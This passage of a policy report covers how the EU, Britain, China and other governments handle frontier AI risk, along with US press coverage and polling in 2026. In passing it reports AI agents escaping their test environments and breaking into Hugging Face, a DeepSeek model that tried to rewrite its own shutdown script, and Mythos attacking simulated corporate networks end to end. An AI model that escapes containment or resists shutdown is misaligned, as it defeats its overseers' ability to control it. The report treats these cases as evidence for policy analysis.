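Any such case would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and several lawyers doubted that it did. The Commission could make two arguments in reply. First, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, although the companies had not meant their agents to reach the real world. Second, the Act requires developers to reduce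 systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This argument is stronger for models already on sale than for the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Late reporting might be easier to prove than poor containment. OpenAI's leaders knew about the Austrian incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on September 5, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed its report.

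The AI Office is also short of people. In July it had 145 staff, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

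The EU also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly every company that the AI Office would most want to investigate is American, so officials have a reason to be cautious that is unrelated to the evidence.

### British testing without legal power

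AISI began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed its own institute four months later, using similar language, but AISI kept its staff and its close relations with developers. The minister for AI said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI now has more than a hundred technical experts.

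Labour had intended to go further. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, it promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* (2024). It later told a parliamentary committee that it would soon consult on binding rules and give AISI a basis in statute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, still contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted.

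There is a reasonable case for keeping AISI out of regulation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may show an adviser things they would hide from a regulator that could fine them. The paper still supported a narrow law on frontier safety, and such a law could give the legal powers to a different body.

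In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had failed for lack of enforcement. The comparison supports his argument that a state needs expertise as well as laws. But the inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, and AISI has no equivalent right to examine models.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made much the same criticism. The committee, which has members from three parties, found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require reports of incidents or stop a release. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

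### How London and Brussels responded to Mythos

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. AISI has run the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with older models, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Some of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no monitoring and no security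 staff defending it, so the result applies best to poorly defended organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", a valuable judgement because the institute had no commercial stake in the model.

In May, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the company network in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly a fifth of the time. Solving the second simulation is stronger evidence.

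AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This change raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

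These findings did not lead to binding rules. In a statement to Parliament on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister cited the cyber trend AISI had reported but spoke mostly about the summer's runaway agents. One was AISI's own agent, which had gone beyond what its operators intended during a test with internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published what it found. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving agents.

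In October, ministers began considering whether a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and urged companies not to release systems they could not control, though he had no power to stop them.

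The European Commission was in a weaker position when Anthropic announced Mythos. It could not compel access to any model until August, and Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected partners, so the company's lawyers might have argued that it was not on the European market. By September 10, five months after the announcement, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to the later Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

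Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and even Google DeepMind, based in London, belongs to an American company. Anthropic chose to give AISI early access, probably in large part because AISI had skilled testers. Such access can disappear. In June the US government abruptly restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, and the Cabinet Office said AISI's tests of the next generation followed work with developers "and the US Government".

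The EU can use access to its large market as leverage, but a developer that dislikes its conditions can sell a model there later or not at all. The EU and Britain have therefore turned to diplomacy. Virkkunen is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and the Commons committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a convention on AI safety.

### Whether an early law helped

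Supporters of early legislation can point out that the EU's enforcement powers took effect on the date set in 2024, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Congress was still considering bills that summer and had passed none by December. The EU's rules also cover dangers that are not in the news. Since 2025 the Code has required its signatories to assess the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, whereas Trump's order of June 2026 dealt only with hacking, because Mythos could hack. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that officials should not neglect those other dangers just because no "warning shot" had occurred.

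But officials still waited for incidents before taking a tougher approach to the leading developers. The Commission had listed recall among its powers before August, but its spokesman first linked it to particular incidents in September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed months of negative news coverage. An early law probably makes routine supervision less dependent on incidents, but it has not yet done so for the use of stronger powers.

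Critics can fairly argue that the EU's law has fallen behind the technology. It was written to regulate products on the market, while some of the worst behaviour of 2026 happened inside companies, before release. The law's age is not the only reason for this gap, because the American kill switch bill, drafted in July 2026, also excludes incidents during testing. Britain did not get a more modern law by waiting, since its ministers had to look for room in a cybersecurity bill that was already under way.

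The AI Act is also easier to update than most laws, because the Commission can change the compute threshold and the AI Office can seek a revised Code. But the research exemption is part of the Act itself, so removing it would take new legislation. A court could narrow it sooner, but only if officials first bring a case.

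## China and other governments, 2023 to 2026

The Chinese government gained the power to keep chatbots off the market in August 2023, three years before the European Commission gained a similar power over models. Chinese officials were then mainly worried about political content. They have since also warned about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but mostly in non-binding guidance for companies.

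### How the danger reached Beijing's agenda

China has no competitive elections and the Communist Party controls the press, so voters and journalists could do little to make its leaders address dangerous AI capabilities, but scientists had a better chance. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Bengio and other foreign researchers in proposing "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and helping make weapons of mass destruction.

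Four months later, the party's Central Committee adopted a reform plan that called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and a professor gave the lecture. Xi said China needed ways to detect AI risks early and respond to emergencies.

The order of events suggests that the scientists had some influence, but the party deliberates in secret and had other reasons to be interested. It already treated social stability and state security as closely related, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it for a leaked database, banned political speech or an AI model that escapes human control. Warning about AI also helps China present itself abroad as a responsible power while it seeks a larger role in writing international rules.

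None of these steps followed an AI disaster or a public outcry. The Chinese case is therefore evidence against the idea that a predicted danger needs news coverage or a focusing event to reach a government's agenda.

### Which rules bind companies

Registration is China's strongest instrument. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices. In practice, officials also test the model themselves by asking it questions, and they can delay its launch.

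A national standards committee published the usual tests in February 2024. It listed 31 risks, from content that undermines socialist values to inaccurate answers, and expected at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The committee also asked companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for those dangers.

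| Instrument | Date | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | August 2023 | Binding |
| Basic security requirements for those services | February 2024; a national standard from November 2025 | Formally advisory, but officials use them to judge applications |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Advisory |
| National emergency plan, revised to include AI safety | February 2025 | Directs government bodies |
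| Cybersecurity Law, amended to cover AI | January 2026 | Binding law, but its AI clause mainly commits the state to monitor risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidance |

China has therefore been at level 5 for public services since 2023, but it is closer to level 2 for dangerous capabilities. The trade publication Compliance Week argued in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) that Beijing would not need a new control if a Chinese company built a model like Mythos. That is partly right, since officials could refuse to register such a model. But the rules exempt models that a company develops and uses only internally, and the American agents escaped during internal tests. The rules also fit downloadable weights poorly, because a company can publish weights without running a service.

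The Safety Governance Framework covers the most serious dangers but has no penalties. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle referred to threats to human survival. Both versions also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which is close to the idea of uplift, but neither specified a level of ability at which a company must stop.

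In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect improper behaviour, block it and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. They were issued two months before the Hugging Face break-in, which is some evidence that China's system can prepare for a danger before it makes news.

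Other work that year had less to do with frontier risk. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities were building a test for AI models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented facts. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the Supreme People's Court decided that providers are liable for harm from AI software only if they are at fault. The court's official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Like Senator Hawley's bill, this leaves judges to decide what a careful developer would have done.

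A Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that Beijing was speeding up research for a broader AI law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes planned standards that would apply from a system's development onwards and could close the gap for internal models. The reports gave no timetable.

### What Chinese developers test for

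Some Chinese companies had promised more than the registration rules required. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety pledges that December. State-backed researchers also tested for the dangers that most worried their American counterparts. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory found none of the models it tested in the red zone, but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT agent that month. The laboratory's finding did not lead to a binding biology rule in China either.

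DeepSeek published a summary of its own risk policy on December 3, 2026. It covers cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek will test every model it intends to publish without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not travel with the weights. It then compares the model's ability in each area with that of other companies' models:

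- L1 is below the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish the weights after ordinary safety checks;
- L2 matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones, and requires further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee;
- L3 matches or exceeds the best closed models, and DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is well short of a red line.

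The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and departments, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek has promised not to go ahead with a release if the risk is unacceptable.

Testing without filters is a strength, because anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without them. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

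The tiers are weaker because they depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model can fall into a lower tier without being any safer. DeepSeek's possible defense, that a second model adds little danger once everyone has an equally capable one, repeats the mistake of comparing a new model with earlier AI models instead of with no AI.

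DeepSeek's four areas closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice, and its policy uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk". This suggests that European law influenced the policy more than any Chinese rule did, though DeepSeek also drew on the red lines in the newer version of the Shanghai framework.

Another Chinese company, MiniMax, limited its M4 model after finding that it could break published encryption schemes, discover serious software flaws and attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026) reported this in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the party-run newspaper *Global Times*. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and offered them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions, much as Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners. An academic whom Ma interviewed called the companies'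 new limits "self-initiated", but that description may be incomplete because Chinese officials often guide companies privately.

In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might soon change, because Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was quickly catching up with the best models. By early December, the companies had acted before regulators.

### Beijing's reaction to Mythos and the escaped agents

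The clearest official statement about Mythos came on September 13, five months after Anthropic announced the model. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a government publication that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security nationwide. Like the White House in June, he was concerned with hacking. He treated foreign models as the source of the danger.

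Chinese officials were less direct about the July break-ins. A mid-September Reuters article on Beijing's position, carried by The Straits Times, quotes none of them on the subject. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", but he was probably not responding to the break-ins, because the conference was already under way on July 17, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders.

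The break-in gave Chinese developers a good argument for open weights, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. In August, however, a Chinese model also escaped, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a closed test environment at AISI in Britain.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful as the first of its kind between the two countries, but it required little of either and included no way to check compliance.

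The Trump administration resumed contact in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre. The July break-ins came after that decision but may have influenced what the governments discussed. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks did not cover chip export controls, which China most wants lifted. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

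Xi visited Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The texts commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, but don't commit them to testing or delaying any model.

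Trump rejected closer cooperation on AI on September 26, the day after Xi left. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On September 29, hours before he signed the White House accord with American companies, he repeated that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He argued that this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. He had not cancelled the dialogue, which is compatible with his refusal to work with Xi if the governments only warn each other of accidents.

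On November 10, Bessent said the next talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, which would be more ambitious than an alert system (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On December 8, Ma mentioned the agreement to hold a dialogue but did not mention a November meeting.

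Even a well-run channel would depend on the developers, because a government can't warn another country about break-ins that nobody has noticed, like those by Anthropic's agents.

### Each country as the other's reason not to slow down

American opponents of a slowdown argue that China would use the time to catch up. Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson was still making the same argument against heavy regulation in late September. In December, Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace, also opposed an American pause unless it was part of a global pause that included China.

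There is good evidence that Chinese developers are close enough to benefit from an American pause. GLM-5.2 and M4 are highly capable, and neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax has stopped building stronger models. Beijing has not offered to slow down in return for American restraint. But Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" weakens his argument, since a short delay is less risky for a country with a large lead. Johnson's warning also treats a pause and ordinary regulation as the same thing. China already requires companies to register public AI services before launch, and its developers have still caught up quickly.

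*Asia Times* (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who took Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared losing, and who thought further American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. *Global Times* has called Amodei's proposals self-interested, much as David Sacks did. Chinese suspicion of American motives is understandable, since the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years while asking it to cooperate on safety.

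The warnings may still be true. According to Liu, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay that a purely commercial strategy would avoid. China's own framework also describes loss of control as a possible threat to human survival. If Chinese officials believe that, they have the same reason as the Americans to want both countries to move more carefully.

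Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Each government can cite the other's progress as proof that restraint would be foolish, and any progress it makes gives the other the same argument. An agreement that each side could verify would break this pattern, but the incident channel provides no means of verification.

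### Governments without a frontier developer

Most governments have no AI company to register or unreleased model to test. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan studied how African governments discuss AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated each government's tone and how much weight it gave to development and to safety.

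The study opens with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." All thirteen national strategies rated high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high on safety, and those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low. Even governments that discussed safety at length wrote mainly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and paid little attention to the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models or to the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

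The ratings are judgements, and the sample is small. Iluobe and Selvan chose statements in which AI was the main subject and left out some material because of language. Speeches and strategies can also differ, as in Ethiopia, whose strategy rated medium to high on safety while its leaders' statements rated low. The broad finding is still convincing because it holds across many countries with different incomes and political systems.

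Iluobe and Selvan consider whether AI safety is a luxury for countries that are short of electricity, clinics and schools. They think this explains only part of the pattern, since AI-generated disinformation and other harms have already reached African countries, and large technology firms help decide which issues seem urgent. Both points are fair, but they apply best to more immediate harms. A government that cannot examine a frontier model can do little alone about AI that helps people cause a pandemic or agents that escape human control, so leaving those dangers out of a national strategy may be a sensible use of scarce staff. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that such risks need international coordination.

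India has far more engineers and more diplomatic influence, but its government also put development first. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 mentioned loss of control among the risks, but favoured innovation over restraint and recommended against a new AI law for now. India had also started an AI safety institute that year, as a network of universities and other bodies.

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth meeting in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Only one of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. Dozens of governments endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. The India declaration was easier to sign because it was voluntary and focused on spreading AI's benefits. Many governments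 that had been absent from Bletchley took part, but the summit gave less time to the dangers that had prompted the first meeting.

China offers these countries another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. It is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Asia Times, China's partners come mainly from the Global South. The organisation could give these countries a say in rules that American and European officials have mostly written without them. But few of its members can test a frontier model, so most would have to rely on what developers or the Chinese government chose to show them.

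## News coverage and public opinion, 2022 to 2026

A common explanation of why democracies act on a danger is that the press reports it, the public becomes alarmed, and politicians respond. Each step needs its own evidence, because newspapers may report other problems with AI, the public may care more about something else, and politicians may act for other reasons.

### What the press covered

After the launch of ChatGPT, Swedish newspapers published many more opinion articles about AI, but few focused on long-term or existential risk. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. Of the 318 they found, they judged 74 to be really about AI. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist each classified a share of these by whether the main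 argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. They counted 31 articles on short-term risk and 11 on long-term risk.

Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles. Politicians wrote 14 by the paper's count, but its breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 of these, none mainly about long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the Swedish debate. This fairly describes the opinion pages, but they did not measure what parliament discussed or what the public thought, so the study can't show whether the press, politicians or voters took up the issue first. One person can also affect counts this small, since a single author wrote all four articles by mathematicians.

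News coverage elsewhere had a similar emphasis. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms each article described, after checking its answers against their own on smaller samples. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered safety problems and failures. Catastrophe made up only part of the last category, which combines loss of control with ordinary unreliability. In a related analysis of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same researchers placed existential risk fifth of six categories, ahead of only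 environmental risk.

Right-wing and left-wing American outlets often covered different risks within the same category. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets, often as officials making AI "woke", and in 36% of those from left-wing outlets, often as far-right propaganda. Very few articles in left-wing outlets mentioned AI helping with biological weapons. In writing about safety, right-wing outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick.

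Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of fewer than a fifth of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample favours free outlets. The sample also ends before any leading developer had applied its stronger biology safeguards. Bruinsma and colleagues review research that found AI coverage rises sharply around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. The Mythos announcement, the July break-ins and the September warnings were all events of that kind, so the mix of topics in 2026 probably differed from the mix in the sample.

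### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

By September 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. In a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC Center, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad (*Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, International Business Times, 2026).

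More people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, respondents chose from four options: 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

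Support for regulation was even broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This question poses no trade-off for people who already want a slowdown. Reuters/Ipsos offered a better test by asking people to choose between developing AI safely and keeping the United States ahead of other countries; 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. This result bears on the argument about China that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have used against regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults considered competition with China a highly important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

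Democrats and Republicans differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted. Similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritise human control. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5 found majorities of both parties in favour of stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were much more likely to call the risks "very serious" in a September 18–21 poll for *The Economist*. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats also gave gloomier answers in an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

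| Answer | Reported by | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | – | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | 商傳媒 | 80% | – | 61% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC News | 40% | 34% | 24% |

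Views also differed by age, with 65% of adults under 30 in the ABC News poll saying AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

### Comparing one poll with another

The share of people who seem worried about an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

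| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May 29–June 3 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| 商傳媒 | Six days ending October 5 | Worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
| ABC News | Released October 21 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

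Differences in the questions are a much more likely explanation for these figures than fear nearly tripling over the summer and then falling by more than half in three weeks. More people will say they are "somewhat concerned" about something than will call it a high risk, because a person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

The answer options a poll offers can change its result. Around March 2026, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area and 30% neutral. Part of the gap is probably because the polls differed in how easily people could give a neutral answer.

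Questions that pollsters repeat are better evidence of change, and the answers to these hardly moved in September. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after Mythos, the break-ins and the insiders' warnings, the figure was 53%. Lange reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) that the share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September. But a three-point rise would be within the usual margin of error unless each poll had about 2,000 respondents or more. YouGov concluded that concern was "rising quickly", so some people who were already worried may have become more so.

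A larger change in American opinion came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same year, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Something other than the 2026 frontier incidents must therefore have caused most of the shift.

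### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not prioritise AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who prioritised AI therefore had some other reason. The rounded figures are too coarse for a precise comparison, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been scarcely more likely than other voters to prioritise AI.

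The July break-ins did not move AI far up voters' list of concerns. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, commissioned the poll. The organisation had good reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

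People can expect a catastrophe and still vote on something else. Some may think it is far away, and others may see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people could relate to the film *Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Voters also did not clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In April, Fox News (2026) had found the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error.

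### Jobs and data centres

Many people who worry about AI are worried about their jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than the 74% who named foreign competition or the 60% who named illegal immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Theusch's main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

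When ABC News asked which consequences of AI were a "high risk", 73% chose the hacking of secure computer systems, 65% the loss of many jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% extinction. Mythos and the break-ins may well have contributed to the high figure on hacking, but nobody can tell without an earlier poll that used the same question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

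Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have become the most visible local issue. In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them, according to ABC News. Opponents mostly give practical reasons. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

This opposition quickly led to binding decisions. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists governments that have temporarily halted construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand.

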